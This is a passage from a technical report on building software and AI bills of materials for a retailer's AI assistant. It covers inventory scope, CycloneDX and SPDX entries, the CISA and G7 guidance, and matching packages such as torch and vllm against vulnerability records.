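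The environments also differ in what an attacker can reach, so a flaw in a package that all three contain could be urgent in one and harmless in the others. The teams update the environments at different times, and each update should produce a new inventory for that environment only.

CISA accepts either one large SBOM or several linked SBOMs. Linked SBOMs suit the retailer better because its AI BOM can describe the whole assistant and point to a separate SBOM for each part. Each SBOM should identify an exact container image, since the name "serving" may refer to two different images while the company gradually replaces an old release.

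Engineers' laptops may need inventories too, because a scan of the company's servers would miss any copies of Ray and mcp-remote running on the laptops.

### Linking a model to its training environment

A model can stay in use after the environment it was trained in has been replaced. Upgrading scikit-learn, for instance, does not remove the discarded words from the retailer's existing ticket classifier. To find affected models, the retailer needs a record of the environment each one was trained in.

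The record should point to a fixed copy of the training environment's inventory, because a link to the environment itself would lead to the new package list after an upgrade. The simplest solution is for the training script to save the output of `pip freeze` and the container image's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, next to the finished model. scikit-learn already stores its own version number in the models it saves, but not the versions of other packages.

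Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training service that creates a more trustworthy record:

1. A developer uploads a dataset, a model definition and the training settings.
2. The service trains the model in a container that it controls, and records the container image, the settings and the use of computing resources.
3. It calculates hashes of the inputs and outputs, so that anyone can later detect a changed file.
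4. It writes an AI BOM with these details and signs it with its own key.

The service also regularly scans its container images for known vulnerabilities with Trivy and puts a summary in the AI BOM. Developers cannot run their own code on it, because such code might falsify the record. This makes the record more trustworthy but the service much less useful. The service handles only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, so the retailer could not use it for either of its models. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

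The retailer doesn't need this much protection to find vulnerable packages, unless it suspects its own engineers of lying about them. A signed record is more valuable when a model comes from another company. The retailer's language model began as somebody else's pretrained model, and the retailer may never learn which packages were used to train it. Its AI BOM should mark that training environment as unknown. If the entry were missing, a reader might assume the whole model was trained in the retailer's own environment.

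### Libraries inside wheels

Python is slow at arithmetic, so packages such as NumPy use libraries written in C or Fortran for heavy calculations. Because users rarely have the right versions of these libraries, maintainers put copies inside the wheel. NumPy's usual Linux wheel contains OpenBLAS, a library for fast matrix calculations. `pip freeze` lists `numpy` but not OpenBLAS, because pip tracks only Python packages.

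The inventory may or may not list CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. PyTorch's usual Linux release on PyPI lists the CUDA libraries as separate dependencies, with names such as nvidia-cudnn-cu12, so an ordinary scan finds them. PyTorch's Windows builds with GPU support include the libraries in the torch wheel itself. If NVIDIA announced a flaw in one of these libraries, a search by package name could find the library on a Linux machine but miss it on a Windows machine with the same version of torch.

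In September 2023, attackers were exploiting a flaw (CVE-2023-4863) in libwebp, a library for reading WebP images. The wheels of Pillow, Python's usual image library, bundled their own copy of libwebp. Updating the operating system's libwebp did not fix that copy, so users had to upgrade to Pillow 10.0.1. Pillow's maintainers announced the problem, but a company that depended on a project with less attentive maintainers might never have heard about it.

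Reichmann and colleagues tested a related case, in which a program calls a compiled library that comes with the operating system. They used libc, the basic C library on Linux. None of the five generators they tested reported it in any of the languages, though the tools ran on default settings and examined only the project. A scan of the whole container image would probably have found libc in the operating system's package records, but those records don't list a copy of OpenBLAS inside a wheel.

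#### PEP 770

In April 2025, Python's developers accepted a partial solution, a packaging proposal called PEP 770, which lets maintainers put an SBOM inside a wheel. Every wheel has a metadata folder whose name ends in ".dist-info", and PEP 770 reserves a subfolder called "sboms" within it. NumPy's maintainers could use that subfolder to declare which version of OpenBLAS they included.

The installer copies the metadata folder into the environment with the package, so a scanner can read the SBOM without downloading the wheel again. The scanner can then add OpenBLAS to the inventory as a component inside NumPy. The best time to write the SBOM is when the maintainers build the wheel, because the build tools have to find the libraries to copy them into the wheel.

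The standard is optional, so a wheel without an SBOM may still contain bundled libraries. The scanner also has to support the new folder, and the SBOM is only as accurate as the build process that wrote it. PyPI does not let maintainers replace a published file, so wheels released before the standard existed will never gain an SBOM. These include the wheels for the retailer's torch 2.5.1, which came out in October 2024.

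When a package bundles other libraries, an engineer can look for their files inside its installed folders. Some scanners try to identify these files from their contents, but a library is much harder to recognize if the maintainers have compiled it into a larger file. The package's build instructions may then be the only reliable source for the library's version.

### Copied code and optional extras

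Developers sometimes copy a file from another project instead of installing its package. The copy has no package name or version, and a fix to the original does not reach it. SGLang's developers adapted unsafe socket code from vLLM, but an inventory of SGLang would not list vLLM.

Reichmann and colleagues put a source file from one of their own packages directly into test projects in six languages. None of the five generators detected it. They cite an industry study that classed 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 as copied, though developers presumably copied some of those lines from their own work.

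Copying an entire package into a project (vendoring) leaves more evidence than copying a single file. The folder usually keeps its name, license and version file, so an engineer can add it to the inventory by hand. For single files, the retailer can do little more than search for comments such as "adapted from" and ask its engineers to record the source when they copy something.

Ray's installed metadata lists every optional extra that Ray offers, such as "default" in "ray[default]", but does not record which ones the retailer requested. It therefore helps to keep the declared list with the installed one.

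Generators that work from project files can list too few packages or too many. Cofano and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy read only one of the two groups of packages in Pipenv's lock files, and so missed the optional ones. But a tool that includes every optional group may list testing software that nobody installed on the production server.

### Notebooks and code from model repositories

Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that mix text with code they can run one piece at a time. A notebook can include a command that installs a package, so the package may never appear in a requirements file. If several notebooks share an environment, a package that one person installs for an experiment becomes available in all of them.

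Some tools look for import statements in notebooks, but the imported name may differ from the package's name. For example, the package opencv-python is imported as "cv2". Import statements also don't usually give a version. Wang and colleagues excluded notebooks from their hand-checked sample as toy projects, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well tools handle notebooks. If the retailer's engineers train a model in a notebook, they should scan the environment after the last cell has run, when all the packages have been installed.

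Some models on Hugging Face need Python files that their authors uploaded with the weights. If the user allows it, usually through a setting called trust_remote_code, the loading library downloads and runs those files. They aren't a package, so pip doesn't record them. A container image may not contain them either, because the download happens after the container starts.

Reichmann and colleagues included tests in which a program loaded a plugin while running. They report that generators found the plugins for Go and Java, but mention no success with Python. The retailer can record such code by listing the model repository and the commit, which identifies one exact version of its files. It should also make the loader use that commit. Otherwise, the author could change the code, and the server might run the new version after a restart while the inventory still described the old one.

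### GPU drivers and hosted APIs

Containers hold most of the software a program needs, but they use the GPU driver of the machine they run on. When a container starts, NVIDIA's tools make the driver's libraries available inside it. A scan of the container image therefore won't show which driver the program uses, and two servers running the same image may have different drivers. The inventory should list the driver because part of it runs inside the operating system's kernel, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

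This information belongs in an inventory of the server, linked to the inventories of the containers that run on it. The retailer can get the driver's version on its own machines with NVIDIA's nvidia-smi command. If it rents a managed service, the cloud provider may choose and update the driver without telling the retailer.

If the retailer stopped running vLLM and sent its requests to a model company's hosted API instead, it would see even less of the software it relies on. The agent environment would still contain a client library, which the inventory should list like any other package. But the serving engine would run on the model company's computers, and the retailer would have no way to find its version or install a fix.

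Official definitions disagree about such services too. CISA counts software used as an online service among a system's possible components, but Reichmann and colleagues exclude it because none of its code runs inside the application. CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format, lists components and services in separate sections. This seems clearest, because a reader can see that the assistant depends on an outside company without expecting a package version to check.

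The retailer should be careful about what it calls a service. An application connects to LiteLLM, the gateway to model providers, through a web address, just as it would connect to an outside company's API. But if the retailer runs the gateway on its own server, it is responsible for updating the gateway's packages and needs a full inventory of the server's software.

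## What each inventory entry should record

A scan of the retailer's training environment produces little more than package names and versions. An engineer needs more information to match each package to advisories and judge whether a flaw matters. Two official documents from 2026, both voluntary, suggest what to record. CISA and its partners wrote one for all software, and the G7's cybersecurity agencies wrote the other for AI systems.

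### The baseline for all software

CISA and its partners published their list of 17 SBOM data fields on 29 July 2026 to replace one from 2021. Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that made it. The other eight describe each component: producer, name, version, identifiers, license, dependency relationships, hash value and hash algorithm.

The producer is whoever created the component. For torch that is PyTorch, even though the retailer downloaded it from PyPI. The 2021 list used the term "supplier", which proved ambiguous when one organization wrote the software and another distributed it. Identifiers, such as a purl or a CPE, are keys for looking up the component in databases. Each component needs at least one, and the author should include all that exist.

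PyTorch publishes several Python wheels for torch 2.5.1, for different operating systems, processors and Python versions. Each has its own hash, which identifies the exact file, as the version number cannot. Installers unpack wheels and don't normally keep them in the environment, so the hash is usually easiest to find in the lock file. If the author has no access to the file, the entry should give the hash as unknown.

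The generation context metadata field records when in the software's life the SBOM was made. An inventory built from a requirements file would be marked "before build", and one built by scanning a finished container would be marked "after build". Readers can use this to judge how far to trust the SBOM's version numbers.

CISA also describes how an author should fill in these fields:

- The SBOM should cover every component, including transitive dependencies. CISA adds that "There is no minimum depth", which might sound like permission to stop anywhere. It actually replaces a 2021 rule that asked only for top-level dependencies.
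- Copies of a component that differ should have separate entries, so the retailer's two versions of torch need one each.
- If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The maker of the retailer's pretrained model presumably knows which packages trained it, and should write "withheld" if it prefers not to tell.
- An author can record copied code as if it were a local version of the original project. SGLang's developers could list the socket code they took from vLLM this way, although somebody first has to remember that they copied it.
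- Authors may leave out files that aren't code but can include configuration files that affect security.

### What the G7 guidance adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its elements for AI systems on 12 May 2026, in seven groups that it calls clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What the retailer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the AI BOM, when and with which tool |
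| System-level properties | 9 | The assistant's version and components, and how customers' messages move between them |
| Models | 13 | The adapted language model and the ticket classifier, with their hashes and origins |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Where the support conversations came from and how sensitive they are |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the assistant, and a link to a hardware inventory |
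| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and a link to vulnerability information |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and figures such as uptime |

The G7 elements add to the general SBOM. A company that filled in only the G7 list could write "PyTorch, vLLM" under "infrastructure software", which is a single element with no version or identifier of its own. It would then have nothing to compare with a vulnerability's affected version range.

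The vulnerability element holds a link to a source of information on known vulnerabilities, such as the system provider's security page. A link is more sensible than a list of flaws, which would soon be out of date, because the provider can keep updating the page. But the retailer is the provider of its own assistant, so links to the advisories of PyTorch, vLLM and the other projects would be more useful.

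### Criticism of the G7 guidance

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but objected to its title. The working group had listed data that could be useful but made none of it mandatory, so "these aren't the minimum elements," he told CyberScoop in *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. In a June memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Nick Leiserson wrote that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They also wanted an open process that included industry and open-source developers, like the one that produced the 2021 SBOM list.

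Friedman and Leiserson instead propose a shorter list of fields for models and datasets, such as name, version, supplier, license and hash. It would accompany a full SBOM that also covers agent software and the layers that connect models to tools. The list includes details that suppliers often don't know or won't disclose, such as which country a dataset came from, and the inventory's author would mark any such gap as a known unknown. They would leave out other elements, such as a model's intended uses, until people agree on a common vocabulary.

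Other specialists were more positive. Dmitry Raidman, chief technology officer of the security company Cybeats, told CyberScoop that the guidance covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and provides a baseline where none existed. Raidman's main complaint was that it deals poorly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein, head of Manifest Cyber, also welcomed the guidance but worried that organizations might find it hard to put into practice. Both have built AI BOM generators, so they know the practical problems and may also gain if more companies want such inventories.

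In SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, Nigel Douglas of the software supply-chain company Cloudsmith argued that documentation written afterwards "doesn't reconstruct origin", a problem the retailer has with its pretrained model. The guidance doesn't say that most of its clusters are hard to measure consistently, though Douglas praised it for admitting this. His remark resembles one that Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* attributes to Friedman.

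The agencies don't seem to have answered their critics directly. The guidance describes the list as a first step, open to refinement, and ANSSI expects it to change as AI does. CISA left AI-specific elements out of its July document, which it published after most of this criticism, and mentioned that discussions about them were continuing.

Friedman's objection matters more for describing models than for finding vulnerable packages, because the fields that identify a package come from the general SBOM and are fairly clearly defined. Raidman's complaint is more serious for finding vulnerable packages, because many flaws in serving engines and agent SDKs matter only with certain settings.

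### One entry for each installed copy

The G7 guidance mentions frameworks and libraries in three places. The cluster on system-level properties includes "all software dependencies and frameworks used in the AI system". The infrastructure software element lists third-party libraries, frameworks and runtime environments. The model description can include the packages and development frameworks that a model depends on. (A dataset element also asks for the software used to create and maintain the data.)

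The working group does try to separate the first two by assigning software that supports or deploys the system to infrastructure. This distinction is hard to apply to vLLM, which deploys the retailer's model but is also part of the assistant. If the retailer followed the guidance literally, it might describe the same copy of torch three times. An engineer who upgraded that copy could then update two of the descriptions and forget the third.

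A better method is to give each installed copy one full entry with a unique label, and to use that label everywhere else. The retailer would have one entry for torch 2.5.1 in the training inventory and another for the newer torch in the serving inventory. The adapted model's description would refer to the training copy by its label, and the infrastructure list to the serving copy, without repeating the version number.

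### A CycloneDX entry for torch 2.5.1

CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, can store all this in a JSON file. Version 1.7 is also an international standard, set out in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), and covers machine-learning models and services as well as software. The following short file describes the copy of torch in the retailer's training environment:

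```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7b1c2f64-0d5e-4a39-9c18-52e6f0a7d3b1",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "framework",
      "bom-ref": "training-torch",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "PyTorch" },
      "name": "torch",
      "version": "2.5.1",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000"
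        }
      ],
      "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "BSD-3-Clause" } } ],
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "retailer:environment", "value": "training" },
        { "name": "retailer:model-file-sources", "value": "internal storage only" },
        { "name": "retailer:weights-only", "value": "not set" },
        { "name": "retailer:usage-checked", "value": "2026-12-01" }
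      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "training-sympy",
      "name": "sympy",
      "version": "1.13.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/sympy@1.13.1"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "training-torch", "dependsOn": [ "training-sympy" ] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "dependencies": [ "training-torch" ] }
  ]
}
```

The row of zeros is a placeholder. A real entry would have the hash of the wheel that the retailer installed.

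| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bomFormat, specVersion | The file's format and the version of that format |
| serialNumber, version (at the top) | A unique number for this inventory, and its revision |
| type | The kind of component; many generators write "library" for every Python package |
| bom-ref | A label that other parts of the inventory can use to refer to this entry |
| manufacturer | The organization that created the component, which CISA calls the producer |
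| name, version (in the component) | The package's name on PyPI, which is "torch" and not "PyTorch", and its release |
| hashes | The hash algorithm (alg) and the resulting value (content) |
| licenses | A standard short name for the license |
| purl | The package's ecosystem, name and version in a single identifier |
| properties | Extra facts, under names that the retailer chose |
| dependencies | Which components need which others; here torch needs sympy, a mathematics library |
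| compositions | How complete the information is |

The last field is there because the example omits torch's many other dependencies. Without it, a reader might conclude that torch needs only sympy. The sympy entry is shortened too and would need the remaining fields in a real inventory. A full file would also have a metadata section with the author, tool and date, and torch's entry would include a CPE if one exists.

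Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format and its version at the top level of the file, but the retailer should also include the optional serial number. CycloneDX lets one inventory refer to a component in another by combining the other inventory's serial number and revision with the component's label. The ticket classifier's entry can therefore point to the training inventory that was current when the engineers trained the classifier.

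CycloneDX has other optional fields for components that are harder to describe. The pedigree field can record patches, which would matter if the retailer used a build like Fedora's, which keeps the version number 2.5.1 but changes some of the code. The evidence field records how a tool identified a component, and it can hold several pieces of evidence, such as a file name and a matching hash, even if they conflict. This would help with a library bundled inside a wheel, where the scanner's identification may be uncertain.

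### Facts about how the retailer uses the software

The four properties in the example go beyond CISA's baseline. They come from CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in torch.load. Its effect on the retailer depends on whether the training scripts set weights_only and where their model files come from. "Not set" means that this version loads files with ordinary pickle, but loading only from the company's own storage makes a malicious file less likely. An engineer can work this out from the entry without reading every script, as long as the last check was recent.

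Other packages need different facts:

| Package | What to record | Flaws it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | The version that trained each saved model | Discarded words left in model files (CVE-2024-5206) |
| ray | Whether the login is on, which addresses it listens on, and which extras the engineers installed | The missing login (CVE-2023-48022) |
| vllm | The model family, and any add-ons such as LMCache or Mooncake | Malicious images (CVE-2026-116177) and flaws in the add-ons |
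| langchain-core | Whether the agent stores message history, and which streaming functions it calls | The missing escape (CVE-2025-68664) |

For software that listens on a network, CycloneDX's services section may be a better place to record details than a package's properties, because it has fields for a service's addresses and whether the service requires a login.

These facts are harder to keep accurate than version numbers, because they can change without a new release. The retailer should probably record only facts that have decided whether a real flaw mattered, along with the date each was last checked. It should also remove them from any copy it gives to other companies, because a list of servers without logins would be very useful to an attacker.

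Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI BOM describes what a system consists of but can't capture its behavior at a particular moment. CycloneDX plans to go further in version 2.0, which will be able to record which tools an agent may call, where a person has to approve an action, and what the agent has done. The release was announced for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December, and existing SBOMs will continue to work.

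### The same information in SPDX

SPDX, the other main format, stores an inventory as a set of elements connected by relationships. Version 3 divides its vocabulary into profiles. A beta text of the standard, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, makes the Core and Software profiles mandatory and those for AI, datasets and security optional.

In SPDX 3, torch is a Package, with fields for its version, purl and download location. The adapted language model is an AIPackage, which has the same fields plus others covering matters such as training and limitations. The entry for torch uses the mandatory Software profile, even though SPDX describes its AI profile as an inventory of frameworks and libraries. A tool that ignores the AI profile can therefore still find torch, although it may not be able to interpret the model's entry.

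Relationships let an inventory record each component once. The retailer can connect both of its models to the same Package for torch or scikit-learn, and SPDX can mark whether a relationship applies during development or at run time. SPDX 3 also records licenses as relationships.

The SPDX format is still changing. In January, SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features might be dropped. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the candidate adds profiles for services, hardware and operations, and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

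Either format can hold what the retailer needs to find vulnerable packages. CISA advises organizations to accept any widely used format that their tools can process, so the retailer may as well choose the one its scanner handles best.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires an SBOM from manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Annex I, the SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format, "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". This is much less than CISA recommends. If a product depends directly on vllm, and vllm depends on torch, an SBOM that lists only vllm could meet the legal minimum.

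The manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its technical documentation and doesn't have to publish it, but must give it to the authorities if they make a reasoned request. The Act also lets the European Commission specify the SBOM's format and contents later.

Under the Act as adopted, the SBOM duty applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. A manufacturer without an inventory may struggle to work out in that time which of its products contain the vulnerable component.

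The retailer's assistant probably falls outside the Act if it is only part of a shopping website. If the retailer also offers customers an app that depends on the assistant, the Act might cover both, because it can treat a remote service as part of the product that depends on it.

Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU's AI Act require providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation, including the versions of relevant software, any pretrained systems or outside tools they used, and an explanation of how the software components fit together. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the Act doesn't require an AI BOM. It also doesn't require a machine-readable list of transitive dependencies, so a provider could satisfy Annex IV with a written document that scanners can't use.

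The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that the G7 elements could help companies with some of this documentation. Article 13, which covers the information providers must give their customers, is mainly about instructions for use, including a system's abilities, limits and maintenance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling this information "SBOM-type disclosures". An assistant that answers questions about orders is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway.

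US law is narrower. Makers of certain connected medical devices must include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the SBOM is inadequate. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda that had required companies selling software to the government to attest to their security practices, and left agencies to judge the risks themselves. Morgan Lewis expects requests for AI BOMs to become more common in contracts, so a business partner may ask the retailer for one before a regulator does.

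## Matching inventory entries to vulnerability records

The retailer's own engineers will mainly use the inventory to look for known vulnerabilities, regardless of who asked for it. A scanner does most of the searching by looking up package names and comparing version numbers. Either step can fail because databases use different names for the same package and some version numbers are more complicated than 2.5.1.

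### The matching procedure

The retailer's inventory identifies its training copy of PyTorch as pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1. A scanner can check this entry in four steps:

1. Put the package name into its standard form. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and periods as equivalent, so "Scikit_Learn" becomes "scikit-learn".
2. Find every record for that package, leaving out any that the publisher has withdrawn. A purl search looks for "torch" in the PyPI ecosystem, while a CPE search looks for a vendor and a product.
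3. Compare the installed version with each record's affected range. A range usually runs from the first affected version to just before the first fixed one, so version v matches if first affected ≤ v < first fixed. Some records give the last affected version instead, in which case that version matches too.
4. Merge records that describe the same flaw under different identifiers, so that an engineer gets one alert for it.

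A record may contain several ranges of affected versions, and the scanner has to check them all. LangChain, for instance, fixed CVE-2025-68664 in both langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. A scanner that checked only for versions below 1.2.5 would wrongly flag 0.3.81 as vulnerable.

### Results for the retailer's packages

| Installed package | Vulnerability | Versions the record covers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
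| torch 2.5.1 | CVE-2025-32434 | Before 2.6.0 | Yes |
| torch 2.5.1 | CVE-2026-24747 | Before 2.10.0 | Yes |
| scikit-learn 1.4.1.post1 | CVE-2024-5206 | Up to 1.4.1.post1 | Yes |
| scikit-learn 1.4.1.post1 | CVE-2020-13092 | Up to 0.23.0 | No |
| ray 2.51.0 | CVE-2025-62593 | Before 2.52.0 | Yes |
| ray 2.51.0 | CVE-2023-48022 | 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 only | No |
| vllm 0.24.0 | CVE-2026-73557 | From 0.20.2rc0, before 0.26.0 | Yes |
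| vllm 0.24.0 | CVE-2026-73559 | Includes 0.24.0 | Yes |
| vllm 0.24.0 | CVE-2026-105756 | Before 0.30.0 | Yes |
| vllm 0.24.0 | CVE-2026-116177 | From 0.10.2, before 0.25.0 | Yes |
| vllm 0.24.0 | CVE-2025-24357 | Before 0.7.0 | No |
| langchain-core 0.3.80 | CVE-2025-68664 | Before 0.3.81, and 1.x before 1.2.5 | Yes |
| langchain-core 0.3.80 | CVE-2026-34070 | Before 1.2.22 | Yes |
| langchain-core 0.3.80 | CVE-2026-44843 | Before 0.3.85, and 1.x before 1.3.3 | Yes |

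The table has eleven matches, and a search of the full databases would probably find more. A match shows that the installed version is in the affected range, but not whether an attacker could use the flaw against the retailer.

Of the three records that don't match, only the vLLM record describes a problem the retailer no longer has. The lists of affected versions in the other two end too early, so a scanner that follows the procedure correctly will miss the dangers of joblib files and Ray's lack of a login.

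### Package names

PyTorch is called "torch" on PyPI, but its CPE uses the vendor "linuxfoundation" and the product "pytorch". For CVE-2025-32434, INCIBE lists the CPE as `cpe:2.3:a:linuxfoundation:pytorch:*:*:*:*:*:python:*:*`, where "a" means application and an asterisk means any value, and gives the version limit of 2.6.0 separately. The vendor name is reasonable because the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts the PyTorch project, but an SBOM generator could hardly derive it from the package name "torch".

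*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) explains that people choose the official CPE names by hand. A tool that finds an installed package therefore needs the official dictionary, or a good guess, to produce the right CPE. It can build a purl automatically from the package's ecosystem, name and version. But purls work only for software that comes through a package manager, so a company can't use one to identify a GPU.

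A purl search can still fail if a database has the wrong package name. GitLab lists CVE-2025-32434 twice. Its entry for torch covers all versions before 2.6.0 and recommends upgrading to 2.6.0. Its entry for pytorch covers all versions up to 2.5.1 and includes the note, "Unfortunately, there is no solution available yet." On PyPI, pytorch is a separate package, just a placeholder with instructions to install torch.

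An engineer whose inventory lists "pytorch" could therefore conclude that the flaw has no fix. The wrong name is easy to use because people call the software PyTorch, and Conda, a package manager many data scientists use, has distributed it under that name. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-24747 also uses the wrong name, so a search for "torch" would find that flaw only through another record.

LangChain causes the opposite problem, because one name covers many packages, including langchain, langchain-core and langchain-aws. Each has its own version numbers, so an inventory entry for "LangChain 1.2" is too vague to match to any of them.

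Purls also distinguish LangChain's Python package, `pkg:pypi/langchain-core@0.3.80`, from its JavaScript one, `pkg:npm/%40langchain/core@0.3.80`. (A purl writes the @ sign in a package's name as "%40".) A scanner that ignored the ecosystem could confuse the vulnerable Python release with the fixed JavaScript release with the same version number.

#### How scanners handle these identifiers

Rosso and colleagues wrote 16 small SBOMs to test how seven scanners handled names, versions and other details. All seven could find a vulnerability from a purl, but Grype and dep-scan ignored the version inside it. Those two used the separate version field in the CycloneDX file and found nothing if it was empty. Only Dependency-Track, an open-source scanner, passed the basic CPE test.

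The scanners also disagreed about a purl with no version. Bomber, FOSSA and Vulert reported the vulnerability, while Dependency-Track and Snyk's command-line tool did not. Either choice is defensible, since reporting it produces false alarms and omitting it misses real flaws. The purl standard defines how to write an identifier but leaves matching to scanner developers.

Most failures produced no useful warning. FOSSA displayed the CPEs it had read from the SBOM but did not use them to search for vulnerabilities. Some developers updated their tools after Rosso and colleagues reported the problems, so these results describe older releases. The retailer can avoid several of these problems by including an exact version in both the purl and the version field.

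### Version numbers

A scanner has to compare each part of a version as a number. One that compared versions as text would put 2.10.0 before 2.6.0, because 1 comes before 6, and would wrongly report that torch 2.10.0 still had the 2025 flaw. Python's version standard, PEP 440, has rules that prevent this mistake, but it also allows suffixes that other version systems don't.

PyTorch's developers publish builds such as 2.5.1+cu121, where the suffix means the build works with NVIDIA's CUDA 12.1 software. Python's version rules sort this build just above plain 2.5.1. If a record covers versions "up to 2.5.1", as GitLab's entry for pytorch does, a scanner that relies only on this order would place the build outside the range. Python's standard packaging library avoids this by ignoring the suffix when it checks such a limit. A record that covers everything before 2.6.0 works with either method.

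Pre-release versions are harder to match. NVIDIA's PyTorch containers have included versions such as 2.6.0a0, followed by part of a commit identifier. The "a0" marks an early test version, which sorts before 2.6.0 and so appears to be in the range "before 2.6.0". But when a developer asks for a version below 2.6.0, Python's rules for choosing packages exclude test versions of 2.6.0, presumably because the developer doesn't want them. A scanner that uses this rule will treat 2.6.0a0 as unaffected.

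Neither result is reliable, because a vendor can build 2.6.0a0 from PyTorch's code at any point during the development of 2.6.0, before or after the developers added the fix. The vendor may also have added the fix itself. The commit identifier is better evidence than the version number, but an engineer would have to look it up in PyTorch's history.

The retailer's scikit-learn version, 1.4.1.post1, has another kind of suffix. Python's rules place it after 1.4.1, but a scanner designed for JavaScript versions might reject it or sort it incorrectly. This matters because the record for CVE-2024-5206 gives 1.4.1.post1 as the last affected version. The record also excludes 1.4.2, which scikit-learn's developers released before they fixed the flaw in 1.5.0. Version 1.4.2 only added support for a new version of NumPy, so it should contain the flaw too. Records that give the first fixed version avoid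 this gap.

#### Ranges based on source code

Some records describe the affected range with commits instead of package versions. OSV's main record for CVE-2025-32434, which it created automatically from the CVE record, covers PyTorch's source code from the beginning up to the commit for release 2.6.0 and lists the version labels in between. The list includes test labels such as "nightly-binary" and most of the release candidates for 2.6.0, but leaves out v2.5.1.

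The likely reason is that PyTorch's developers prepare each release on a separate branch, and the program followed only the history leading to 2.6.0. A scanner that relied on this list would miss the retailer's torch, even though the record's description includes "version 2.5.1 and prior". The record also lacks a PyPI package name, so a scanner searching by purl needs one of the other records for the same flaw.

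#### Declared ranges

If an inventory lists "torch<2.6" without an exact version, a scanner can check only whether that range includes a vulnerable version. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports that known vulnerabilities affected 23.2% of the dependency version ranges specified for the language models it covers. The share of installed packages that were vulnerable may be different, because two teams with the same range can install different versions, one with a flaw and the other without.

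### Fixes that keep the old version number

Linux distributions often backport fixes, meaning they apply the change that fixes a flaw to the version they already ship instead of moving to a newer release. This avoids other changes that might break users' programs. The original version number stays the same, and the distribution adds its own revision number.

Debian 9 kept OpenSSL at version 1.1.0l. By the eleventh revision, Debian's maintainers had added fixes for 25 CVEs, according to *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). A scanner that looked only at "1.1.0l" could report all 25 as unfixed. It should instead compare the full Debian version, including the revision, with Debian's security records.

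An entry's package URL (purl) shows which vulnerability records to use. A purl beginning with "pkg:deb/debian" identifies a Debian package, while one beginning with "pkg:pypi" identifies a package from PyPI, without Debian's changes. A scanner that uses a distribution's records also relies on that distribution's decisions, which may be wrong. For example, Fedora's patch for PyTorch 2.5.1 appears to be incomplete.

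Backported fixes also end up inside Python wheels. When maintainers build a wheel for Linux, they often copy a library from the distribution on their build machine. The igraph package, for instance, contains a copy of the XML library libxml2 from Red Hat. The library's full version is 2.9.1-6.el7_9.6, but a tool that inspects it may recover only 2.9.1, without the suffix that shows which of Red Hat's fixes the copy has.

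Alexopoulos and colleagues found a way to recover the full version. Packaging tools change a copied library's header but leave its program code unchanged, so the researchers calculated a hash of that code and looked it up in a database of old Linux packages. If they found no match, they assumed the maintainers had built the library from its original source code, and called one of the library's functions to get its version. They identified the origin of 216 of the 217 libraries they tested.

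Their method reported no false alarms for these libraries and found 99.5% of the real CVEs. The four existing methods they tested did much worse, and at least two-thirds of the CVEs each one reported were false alarms. Their method works less well across everything bundled on PyPI, where it found the exact origin in 73.4% of cases.

Only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle outside libraries directly, but many others depend on those packages. For ten CVEs in bundled libraries, researchers found 39 packages whose latest versions had a vulnerable copy. Another 312 had code that could reach the vulnerable functions through their dependencies. Searching by package name would find few of these, because the CVEs are listed under the bundled libraries, such as libxml2.

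### Merging duplicate records

The flaw in torch.load has at least four identifiers. Besides the CVE number, OSV lists one from GitHub (GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6), one from Python's advisory database (PYSEC-2025-41) and one from Bitnami, a company that packages software for servers. A scanner that didn't merge them could send the retailer four alerts about one copy of torch.

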